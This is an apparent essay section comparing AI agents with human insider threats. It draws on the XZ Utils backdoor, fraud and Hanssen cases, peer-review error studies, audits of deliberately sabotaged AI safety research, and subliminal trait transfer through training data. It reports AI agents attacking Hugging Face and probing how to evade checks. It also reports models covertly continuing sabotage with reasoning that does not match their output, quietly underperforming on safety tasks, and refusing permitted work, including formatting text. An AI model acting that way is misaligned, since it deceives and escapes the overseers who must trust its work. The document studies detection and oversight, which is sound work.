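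That spring, newcomers to the project's mailing list began to complain that Collin was too slow. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that his health limited what he could do. The newcomers kept complaining, and one of them urged him to hand the project over. In late June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". The complaints probably came from fake accounts meant to push Collin into giving Tan more control. The AI agent in the UK incident used the same tactic on a maintainer four years later.

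By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and from March 2023 also published the new versions. The Intercept (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. On 24 February 2024, more than two years after the first patch, Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor, a hidden feature that let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Version 5.6.1, also with a backdoor, followed on 9 March.

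### What other people had reviewed

Collin reviewed Tan's early patches, which still seem to have been sound, so he was right to accept them. But a patch shows whether its author can program, not what the author intends to do later. Each correct approval made it more reasonable to give Tan access to make changes without review.

In 2021, Tan replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure version. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an Ars Technica article that describes this change as suspicious in retrospect but unnoticed at the time. It is unknown whether Tan meant any harm by it.

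In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen sent XZ Utils a change that made part of the program faster. Collin reworked the code before it went in. The backdoor later relied on this change, but the change was harmless on its own and could have been an innocent improvement. Collin could have understood every line without finding a reason to refuse it.

In February 2024, another change introduced a typo that left one of the program's own protections switched off. The project's records list Collin as the person who added the change. The timeline's author thinks he probably missed the typo, although Tan could have forged the entry.

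The people who assemble versions of Linux also had to decide whether to include the new release. Debian added it to its development version within two days. Tan emailed Richard Jones, who works on Fedora, to press for the update there. Jones later told other Fedora developers that reviewers would very probably have missed the backdoor "even if we'd spent days inspecting" the release. Specialists did work out how the backdoor operated once they knew it was there, but it was effectively invisible to someone deciding whether to accept a routine update.

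The backdoor produced visible symptoms. In early March, Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults in programs. Jones (2024) recalled seeing them in his own projects too, and the Fedora developers told Tan. Tan published a supposed fix, which the timeline describes as an effective misdirection, and then released version 5.6.1. Asking the maintainer about a fault is normal and usually the quickest way to get it repaired, but here it let the attacker supply an innocent explanation.

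### Slow logins and a lucky discovery

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed Valgrind errors and logins that used a lot of processing power on some of his Debian machines. In his report of 29 March 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ Utils, then found that the problem was in the original.

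The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), an alert advising users to return to an earlier version and look for signs of malicious activity. Few people had installed the new versions by then. According to Freund, the Linux distributions that had adopted them had mostly done so in pre-release versions. Fedora 40 avoided the worst effects partly because its developers had paused updates before a test release, which Jones attributed to luck.

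So the backdoor was discovered because it had a fault and one person was willing to investigate a half-second delay. Nobody found it by reviewing the code. "Chance" may slightly overstate the case, because the symptoms would have reached more people as the new versions spread, and someone else might have investigated them. But a faster backdoor with fewer errors would have given them nothing to investigate.

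Another developer had meanwhile nearly stopped the attack without knowing about it. In late February, this developer proposed removing the link between XZ Utils and another Linux component as part of a general cleanup, and other developers accepted the proposal on 5 March. The backdoor needed that link, so the change would apparently have defeated it in later versions of Linux.

Little of the work was malicious. Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping only eight changes, according to Collin's statement, *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024). Collin still needed two months to finish his review notes and publish clean versions, even though he knew whose work to distrust.

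### How long insiders go undetected

The backdoor was public for 33 days before Freund found it. Insiders who steal from their employers usually go undetected for much longer. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, used US Secret Service case files to examine 67 cases of insider fraud, mostly at US financial companies. On average, the insider had worked for the organisation for more than five years before the first known fraud, and almost 32 more months passed before anyone detected it.

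A larger and more recent set of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each investigator described the largest completed case they had handled between January 2024 and September 2025.

| | Cummings and colleagues | ACFE |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 67 | 2,402 |
| Time to detection | 32 months on average (47 cases) | 12 months (median) |
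| Junior staff | 18 months on average | 8 months (median) |
| Managers | 33 months on average | 14 months (median) |
| Owners and executives | not separate | 23 months (median) |
| How people found the fraud | audit 41%, complaints and suspicions 39%, software 6% | tips 43%, internal audit 15%, management review 13% |

The 32-month figure may be high even for the cases in the older study. Managers and junior staff each made up about half of the insiders whose position was known, so their separate averages imply an overall average of about 25 months. The two calculations probably cover different sets of cases. Almost all the insiders in the study had also been convicted in court, and organisations may be more willing to involve the police when a fraud has been long and costly. Detection may also have become faster since then, as ACFE's median was still 18 months in its 2016 edition.

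In both sets of cases, senior people went undetected for longer. They had wider access and fewer people checking their work. Cummings and colleagues also found that most insiders needed no technical skill, because they used access their employer had given them. When someone's job is to transfer money, a fraudulent transfer looks like a routine one.

Co-workers and customers exposed many of the frauds. In ACFE's cases, 55% of the tips came from employees, and almost a third came from customers and suppliers. In one of the bank cases, though, a temporary employee stole more than $92,000 in deposits from 12 customers in three months. All 12 complained that their money was missing, but the bank began to investigate only after the twelfth complaint. Staff could presumably treat any single missing deposit as a clerical error, but a list of all the complaints would have looked like theft much sooner.

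### Why a delay is not a catch rate

These figures cover only frauds that somebody found. Suppose 100 employees steal from their employers and investigators only ever find 40 of them, half within a year. The median delay is 12 months, and it would be the same if investigators had found all 100, half within a year. Unlike researchers who plant faults to test reviewers, fraud investigators don't know how many cases they missed.

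The delay also depends on which action counts as the first harmful one. For XZ Utils, the delay was 33 days counted from the first release with a backdoor, but about nine months counted from the Hans Jansen change.

The number of thefts in each case isn't enough to work out how often reviewers catch a theft, because reviewers may not have looked at every one. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months and had a known number of thefts averaged 58 thefts each, leaving out one case with 756. (The published averages imply that there were only about ten such frauds.) If a reviewer looked at every theft and caught one in 58, the catch rate per review was 1.7%. If a reviewer looked at only one theft in 20, there were about three reviews per fraud and one of them succeeded, so the catch rate per review was about a third. If a customer's complaint exposed the fraud, the case may contain no information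 about reviewers. Counting only long frauds also leaves out thieves who were caught after one or two attempts.

The shares by method have a similar limitation. Management review found 13% of the frauds in ACFE's sample, but that isn't the share of reviewed frauds that managers caught. Managers could catch nine in ten of the frauds they review and still account for a small share of the total, if they never review most frauds. Software may also look less effective than it is. Cummings and colleagues suggest that it may have stopped some frauds before they did any damage, and those would never have become cases.

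ACFE also reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. To use that figure, a reviewer would also need to know what share of honest employees show the same signs, which a sample of fraud cases cannot provide.

### Robert Hanssen's explanations

Robert Hanssen's case shows how such warning signs look to colleagues. Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mostly on catching Soviet spies, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in November 1979. The FBI arrested him 21 years later, in February 2001. He had stopped twice, and spied for a little over nine of those years. His information contributed to the execution of at least three people who were secretly helping the United States.

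The Inspector General of the US Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, later investigated how this had gone on for so long. The public summary, *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), describes a series of warning signs.

| When | Warning sign | What the FBI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 1987 | Hanssen told a Soviet defector sensitive information | A supervisor heard about it but took no formal action and kept no record |
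| 1990 | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported unexplained cash in Hanssen's home | A supervisor dismissed the concern |
| 1992 to 1994 | He broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files | He said he was exposing a security flaw, and nobody questioned this |
| 1996 | A background check raised several concerns | Nobody resolved them |
| 1995 to 2000 | Technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software | He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and nothing happened to him |
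| Until 2001 | He searched the FBI's files for his own name and address | The system could record searches, but nobody checked his |

Hanssen's colleagues noticed several of these signs and explained them away. Some of the explanations would have been easy to test. For example, a technician could have said whether connecting a colour printer required software for breaking passwords. It is less certain what the brother-in-law reported, because he and the supervisor remember their conversation differently. DOJ OIG concluded that the brother-in-law had said enough to justify some follow-up.

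Hanssen's character also made an innocent explanation easier to believe. His colleagues saw him as a religious family man with strong anti-Communist views, and he did not spend lavishly. Even so, several colleagues decided he could not be trusted with secrets and tried informally to keep sensitive information from him.

The FBI had no central place to collect the signs that different people had noticed. OpenAI had the same problem when the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board that other staff had seen.

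The failure to catch Hanssen's searches was different, because nobody had to explain them away. The FBI did not check search records unless someone had already made an allegation. A reviewer who read Hanssen's could have seen the danger. He made thousands of improper searches, including some about the investigation that was looking for him. In DOJ OIG's view, he would have struggled to invent an innocent reason for repeatedly searching for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians.

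Readers of the table already know that Hanssen was a spy, so each sign looks stronger in hindsight. Many people who mishandle secret documents are only careless, and the Inspector General accepted that Hanssen's security breaches did not necessarily point to espionage. But the breaches did show that he was unfit to handle secrets, and the FBI could have removed his access for that reason without deciding whether he was a spy.

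More suspicion would have done harm too. During the 1990s the FBI became convinced that the spy was a particular CIA officer, who was in fact innocent. Investigators read too much into the officer's behaviour, which was ambiguous and sometimes looked suspicious, and they stayed committed to their theory although a long investigation found no conclusive evidence. Meanwhile, Hanssen's colleagues were explaining away real warning signs about him. The FBI turned to Hanssen in late 2000 because it received information identifying him as the spy, not because a reviewer had put the signs together.

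### How far an AI agent resembles an insider

The comparison with AI agents is strongest on how trust is earned. Tan had done useful work for more than two years before releasing the backdoor, and the insiders in the financial cases had typically been employed for more than five years before their first known fraud. A clean record shows how someone behaved with the access and opportunities they had at the time. Likewise, an agent that has handled a thousand small tasks well has given little evidence of what it would do as administrator of a company's network. The insider cases show that reviewers who approve only good work can still end up trusting the wrong person, though they cannot show whether an AI system would behave well in order to gain access later.

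Organisations can record an AI agent's actions much more completely than a person's. In the 1980s an FBI team tried to find who had betrayed two Soviet sources, but records were so poor that the team could not establish which employees had known about the sources. A company can keep a log of every command an AI agent runs. The log helps only if someone reads it or searches it with a suitable program. Hanssen's searches, for example, were recorded, but nobody read the record.

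Agents are also much easier to test. Researchers can't rerun Hanssen's decision in 1985 to see how often he would offer secrets to the Soviet Union, but they could restart the agent from the UK incident at the same point as often as they liked. They can also plant harmful actions in an agent's work, which would be hard to do with real employees stealing real money. The tests are less informative when a model recognises them, just as a person who suspects an integrity test may behave better.

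The usual ways of finding insiders who do harm may work less well for agents. Most fraud tips come from people who notice something odd and decide to report it. An agent has no unexplained cash for anyone to notice, and its closest co-workers may be other agents. METR's investigators found no agent at OpenAI that tried to tell a human about the attack. People outside the organisation can still report problems, as the student in the UK incident did.

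Delays of months would be far too long for agents. In the longer financial frauds, insiders averaged fewer than two thefts a month, excluding the case with 756 thefts. An agent could take as many harmful actions in a few minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took control of several parts of its network within a day, so even a tip the next day would have come too late. It is more useful to measure how many actions an agent can take before someone stops it than how many days pass.

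Many copies of an agent can also work together. Only 13 of the financial fraud cases involved collusion, mostly with outsiders. Losses are larger when people do collude. In ACFE's cases, the median was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Recruiting an accomplice is risky for a human insider, because the other person may refuse and report it. Copies of the same AI model, however, probably share many tendencies, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. This similarity also helps reviewers, because a fault in one copy is a reason to examine all of them, whereas a bank learns little about one clerk by testing another. The developer can also withdraw the whole model.

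Review can also prevent harm by deterring people from attempting it. Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A reviewer's catch rate doesn't include the attempts that review deterred. It is unclear whether the prospect of review would deter an AI agent in the same way. Faced with the prospect of an automatic check, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to find out how to evade it.

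## Planted errors in research

AI developers increasingly use agents to run experiments, including experiments on whether a safety method works. An agent that sabotaged one of these could lead its developer to drop a good method or trust a bad one. Its reviewers would have less to go on than Hanssen's colleagues had, because disappointing experiments are an ordinary part of research, while unexplained cash is unusual. The final report can look the same whether the idea was wrong, the researcher made an honest mistake, or somebody deliberately made the experiment fail.

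A surprising result is also weak evidence of a planted error. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked researchers at Redwood Research to predict the results of six AI safety experiments before anyone ran them. The researchers got about 40% of the answers fully right and about a third wrong. An auditor who investigated every surprise would therefore spend a lot of time on honest work.

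Reasonable choices can also change a finding. In a project published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data on football matches and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. As far as anyone knows, none of them wanted a particular answer. They made different choices, such as which other factors to allow for, and a reviewer who read only one of the analyses would probably have found it sensible. The reviewer could not tell that someone had picked an analysis for its answer without knowing what else that person had tried.

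### Errors planted in medical papers

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks a few experts to read it and recommend whether to accept it, a process called peer review. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with planted errors.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious paper about a migraine drug and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The about 200 who reviewed it found roughly a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

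Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight. Smith (1997), the journal's editor at the time, wrote in the editorial *Peer review* that no reviewer found more than five and 16% found none.

The largest experiment also took place at the *BMJ*. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that 607 reviewers received the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Not everyone reviewed every paper, and *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, reports between 418 and 522 reviewers per paper.

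| Experiment | Errors in each paper | Reviewers per paper | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | about 200 | about a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | about a quarter |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor | 418 to 522 | 29% to 33% of the major errors |

These reviewers took their time, spending nearly two hours on a paper in the *BMJ* trial, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of such trials. They were also reading about their own field and had agreed to act as reviewers. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, only some of the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study. The number of weaknesses they found did not differ significantly from the number found by the others, so the artificial setting probably does not explain why reviewers found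 so few.

Reviewers who missed one weakness also seem to have been more likely to miss others. If each reviewer had an independent chance of just under a quarter of finding each of the eight weaknesses, about 11% would have found none, but 16% found none. Some reviewers were evidently worse than others at finding weaknesses, so extra chances to catch a problem help less than they would if the chances were independent.

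A reviewer can reach the right verdict without finding most of a paper's errors. In the second *BMJ* paper, reviewers in the comparison group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, yet 76% of them recommended rejection. A reviewer needs to notice only one or two of nine major errors to reject a paper, but a saboteur might need to plant only one to change its conclusion. If a paper contained a single major error and two independent reviewers each had a 29% chance of finding it, both would miss it about half the time.

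Familiar errors were easier to find, as they were in the code-review experiments. In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers found biased randomisation most often. This is a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, and any textbook on clinical trials warns about it. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors in how a paper described the study's context.

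### Whether training helps

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports on the same *BMJ* trial, in which some reviewers attended a workshop and others received a package to study at home. After training, the two groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group.

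Trained reviewers also became stricter: 92% and 84% of the two trained groups recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. All three papers were badly flawed, so the trial can't show how many sound papers the trained reviewers would have rejected. But they found more of the errors, which strictness alone would not explain.

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found ten trials of training. Only one measured how many errors reviewers found, and in that trial trained reviewers found about half an error more, out of nine. Cochrane had little confidence in most of the evidence. A course of a few hours may be too short, and none of the trials tested the effect of years of specialised practice.

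Researchers have also tested AI reviewers on errors that nobody planted. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the others may have been real, since the papers could contain unrecorded errors. Models have since improved so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

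### Ability and inclination

The errors in the medical papers imitated honest mistakes. When the researcher is an AI model, we also need to know whether it could sabotage the work unnoticed and whether it would try. Experimenters can test whether it could by telling a model, or a person standing in for one, to sabotage the work. This test doesn't show what a model does when nobody has asked for sabotage.

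In 2024, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test, with human participants, of how well AI models could mislead people. Participants made a business decision with the help of an AI assistant, which the researchers had told to steer them towards the wrong choice. An assistant that pushed hard misled people much more often than a subtler one, but it also made them much more suspicious. Models at the time therefore had to give up much of their influence to avoid suspicion. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to how large that trade-off is now.

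The participants also had the advantage that the documents contained the right answer to the question they were deciding, so they could notice when the assistant's advice did not fit. Reviewers of research often lack this advantage because they do not know the right answer when they review a new experiment.

### Auditors who knew that half the projects were sabotaged

In November 2026, Shenoy and colleagues published the most thorough test of whether people can recognise sabotaged research. An experienced human researcher, standing in for a future AI agent, carried out ten new AI safety projects as well as possible, then repeated them with the aim of reaching a wrong conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged versions. For each project, the researcher wrote a final report that answered its research question.

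Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety then audited the projects, one version at a time. They completed 104 audits and could spend up to 90 minutes of active work on each. They had the report, the code and results, a log of the commands and file changes that produced them, and two AI-written audits of each project. They could also use AI assistants and run their own experiments. The researchers told them that any given project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

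At the end, each auditor estimated the chance that the project was sabotaged. The median estimate was 54% for the sabotaged projects and 40% for the honest ones. If one picks an audit of each kind at random, the sabotaged project has the higher estimate 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few projects, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

An organisation that used these estimates would have to decide how much suspicion is enough to stop a project. The table shows two of the options, with *d′* calculated from the published rates. *d′* measures how well a reviewer can tell harmful projects from harmless ones.

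| Stop the project if the estimate is at least | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 0.3 |

Neither option would help much where sabotage is rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, and the auditors stopped every project they thought more likely sabotaged than not, only about 1.6% of the stopped projects would really be sabotaged. After 90 minutes of skilled work on each project, the stopped projects would be slightly more likely to be sabotaged than the average project.

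More time may have helped a little. The figure rose from 51% after the first half hour to 56% after an hour and 59% by the end, but that rise could be due to chance.

### Finding the fault

To repair sabotaged research, an auditor has to identify its faults. The 12 projects contained 33 planted faults, 17 of them major, meaning that the right conclusion depended on correcting them. The auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a fault. They fully identified it in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 and missed it in 114. Sixteen of the 33 faults were missed by every auditor.

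Even these figures may overstate the auditors' success. Each auditor could make up to five guesses, and the researchers gave credit if any of them was correct. Auditors often thought the correct guess was unlikely and listed wrong ones beside it, so a team that received the list would still not know what to fix.

In one project, four of the five auditors fully identified one major fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two major faults. A team that corrected the first fault and accepted the rest of the work would still have had a wrong conclusion and would have had more reason than before to trust it.

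On average, auditors fully identified 21% of the major faults, a somewhat smaller share than the *BMJ* reviewers found from papers alone. The auditors had far more information, but these faults had been chosen to mislead. The comparison is also loose because machine-learning experiments and clinical trials go wrong in different ways.

The researcher had rated in advance how easy each piece of sabotage would be to catch. No auditor, human or AI, identified any fault in the two that the researcher expected to be hardest. The auditors were at least as suspicious of those two projects as of the others, so they may have sensed a problem without finding it, but two cases are too few to tell. If a saboteur can predict which sabotage will be hardest to catch and chooses it, the average catch rate overstates how often auditors would catch them.

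### People and AI models as auditors

The best AI models probably did better than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults on average, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% and GPT-6 Astra 26%, compared with 17% for the human auditors. Astra and Fable 5.1 also gave the sabotaged project the higher estimate in 74% and 73% of pairs. The models ran no experiments and did not have the AI-written audits that the human auditors received. Each of these leads over the human auditors could be due to chance, because there were only ten experiments.

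Several models identified faults that no person had noticed, and people identified one that no model had. Two human audits together scored 34%, compared with 22% for one, with partial identifications counted as half. The 34% figure assumes that someone could pick out the correct suggestions from two lists that also contained wrong ones. When Shenoy and colleagues pooled all the reports from people and models, 13 of the 33 faults had still not been fully identified, including 5 of the 17 major ones.

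An organisation that relies on AI auditors also has to trust them. METR's investigators faced this problem when they used one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to read the transcripts.

Some features of the experiment probably made the auditors' work harder than it would be in practice. The saboteur had already seen the honest results and so knew which conclusion to avoid, whereas a real agent might have to guess. All 33 faults came from one person, and another saboteur might be easier to catch. Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

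The auditors also had advantages that people who read an agent's research at work usually lack. They were looking for sabotage, expected to find it half the time, and learned after each audit what they had missed. Those readers would probably be less suspicious of every project, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch less sabotage.

### Do models sabotage research unasked?

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models are inclined to sabotage safety research by giving them an opportunity to do so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each played a research assistant inside an AI company. The tasks involved monitoring or changing the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes the assistant itself. Another AI model simulated the users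 and the computer systems.

The institute found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs, but staff read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out sabotage in these cases. The staff's verdict is only partly reassuring, because they had to decide whether a poor choice was innocent, which Redwood's auditors later found very difficult.

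The institute did see open refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help the institute's own staff, once with formatting some text. Refusals slow down research, but a reviewer can easily notice them.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported similar tests of that model, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. The card does not name the testers, but *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) identifies them as the institute. In these tests, Mythos Preview never sabotaged the research unprompted and hardly ever refused to help.

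The testers then gave the models a record of earlier work in which sabotage had already begun, and watched whether they would continue it.

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning did not match the output, when it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% | 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | not separate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |

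The last column matters as much to a human reviewer as the one before it, because a mismatch means that the model's output gave a different impression from its private reasoning, and someone who read only the output could be misled. If the 65% also held for the later version, Mythos Preview continued sabotage in this covert way in about one run in 22. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives about one in 670, though it must rest on very few cases. The models therefore differ much more than the first column suggests.

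A reviewer who can read the model's reasoning could catch many of these cases. It is less clear how often they would arise, because a model can only continue sabotage it has already begun. Anthropic was disappointed by the result but considers it a fairly narrow weakness in a model that had otherwise improved. Still, the result is consistent with the UK incident, in which Mythos 5 rarely stopped an attack once it had begun.

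The absence of unprompted sabotage is also weaker evidence than it seems. When asked to tell real work from a simulated copy, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time, so it may well have recognised the tests. The system card advises caution about the finding of zero cases. A test of any realistic size could also miss a rare tendency. 300 independent runs without sabotage would be compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 100 sabotaged experiments in 10,000.

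The tests also do not cover every later model. Ticong (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

By contrast, OpenAI reported in 2026 that models had withheld help in its own safety research without saying so, according to Shenoy and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra also completed fewer coding tasks presented as safety research than matching tasks that were not. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which the model stated an intention to hold back. The gap does not prove intent, since something else about the presentation may have made the model perform worse. But someone reviewing one of these failures would have seen only an agent that could not finish a task. OpenAI found the pattern by comparing many tasks with their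 counterparts.

### Repeating the experiment

In an independent replication, a second team answers the same question from scratch and compares its result with the first. The team can discover that a conclusion is unreliable without finding the fault behind it. Redwood's saboteur tried to make each project reach a different conclusion from its honest version. Where this worked, an honest replication would have visibly disagreed with the sabotaged result, even if no auditor had found the fault.

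A failed replication does not show which team was wrong, or that anyone cheated. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. Sabotage does not plausibly explain most of these failures. A failed replication is therefore poor evidence against the researcher, but it is a good reason not to rely on the result yet.

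Replication takes a lot of time. An audit in the Redwood experiment took 90 minutes of active work, while the projects themselves could take up to two weeks. In laboratory science, replication can take much longer. A project in cancer biology planned to repeat 193 important experiments from 53 papers, but it had completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers when it ended in 2021, after eight years. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to repeat it without asking the original researchers.

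Replicating research would take fewer resources if AI agents did the original work, because their experiments often need only computing time and a complete log may already exist. Rerunning the same code is easy, but it will usually reproduce any fault in the code. A second agent that starts from only the research question avoids this problem, although it may share the first agent's blind spots if both run on the same model. If the first agent sabotaged the work, the second might do so too.

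A company could save money by replicating a random sample of experiments. If it repeats one in ten, it has an 88% chance of repeating at least one of 20 sabotaged experiments, but only a 10% chance of catching an agent that sabotages a single important one. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover frequent sabotage, but the company would have to repeat all of the few experiments that determine whether a developer releases a model or trusts a safety method.

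### Stating the analysis in advance

A researcher can also preregister a study, which means publishing the question, the data to be collected and the method of analysis before seeing any results. Preregistration would have forced each of the 29 teams that analysed the football data to commit to a method before knowing which analysis gave which answer.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register such trials in advance. A significant benefit was reported in 17 of the 30 earlier trials but only 2 of the 25 later ones. Registration is a likely reason for the drop, because it made it harder for researchers to pick out whichever outcome had improved, but treatments and standards of care had also changed.

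Preregistration takes much less work than replication, but somebody still has to compare the finished work with the plan. It also offers no protection if the plan itself is poor, and an agent that writes its own plan could deliberately build in flaws. The people who approve the plan would then have to spot those flaws with less material to examine than a finished study provides. Preregistration also hinders exploratory research, because researchers often learn what to measure only after they have seen some results.

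Some checks fall between reading and full replication. According to Shenoy and colleagues, the 2026 study *ResearchArena* found that AI monitors detected more sabotage when they could run and probe what an agent had produced, though they still missed some. Shenoy and colleagues suggest repeating important experiments under slightly different conditions, because a false result would have to remain plausible each time. All of these checks depend on sound materials. If the original study and its replication use the same faulty data, their results will agree, and the wrong result will look more secure.

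## Training data whose harm a reader cannot see

A model learns from training data, a large collection of examples such as texts, conversations or solved problems, and AI models now write some of these examples. Anthropic, for instance, uses its Claude models to generate training data for later ones, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Someone who reads a sample of the data before training begins may catch false statements or dangerous advice, but a model can also learn things from the data that no reader would find there.

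### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that hinted at the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more often than it had before the training. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step reasoning, and some of the traits were harmful.

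In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment and added actors and politicians. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers trained a student on 10,000 that contained only correctly formatted numbers. Training on any numbers might change a model's answers, so they also trained a control student on lists from the same model without the trait. With the Qwen model, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78%.

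Reading all 10,000 lists at ten seconds each would take a person almost 28 hours and would presumably teach them nothing about politicians. Van der Weijden and colleagues did not test human readers, but they trained a simple program to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the bell-curve model this is a *d′* of about 0.1, so the trait was very nearly invisible to inspection. Tiny differences might still add up over thousands of lists, and a program that compared whole datasets might do better. That program would need clean data from the same model for comparison, and it would not reveal what the difference meant.

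### Why the two models must share an origin

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and the student started out as the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models share a starting point, one small enough step of training on anything the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem. It covers only a single tiny step, and real training takes many larger ones, so experiments are needed to show how much of a trait the student picks up.

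A list of page numbers can work in a similar way, since only someone with the right edition of the right book can use it to look up the words. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the model's internal activity corresponds to the book. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Cancelling that shift removed more than half of the student's new cat-related behaviour. A different model represents cats by a different direction, so training it on the same numbers produces little or no cat-related behaviour.

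Blank and colleagues could also predict which traits would transfer. They tested 16 animals. For four of them, including rabbits and giraffes, shifting Qwen's activity directly did not make it favour the animal. Training on numbers failed for the same four.

### How general the effect is

The effect is real but varies with the model and the preference being transferred. Ministral, one of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested, hardly changed. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured those animals. The replication did not test whether harmful tendencies transfer.

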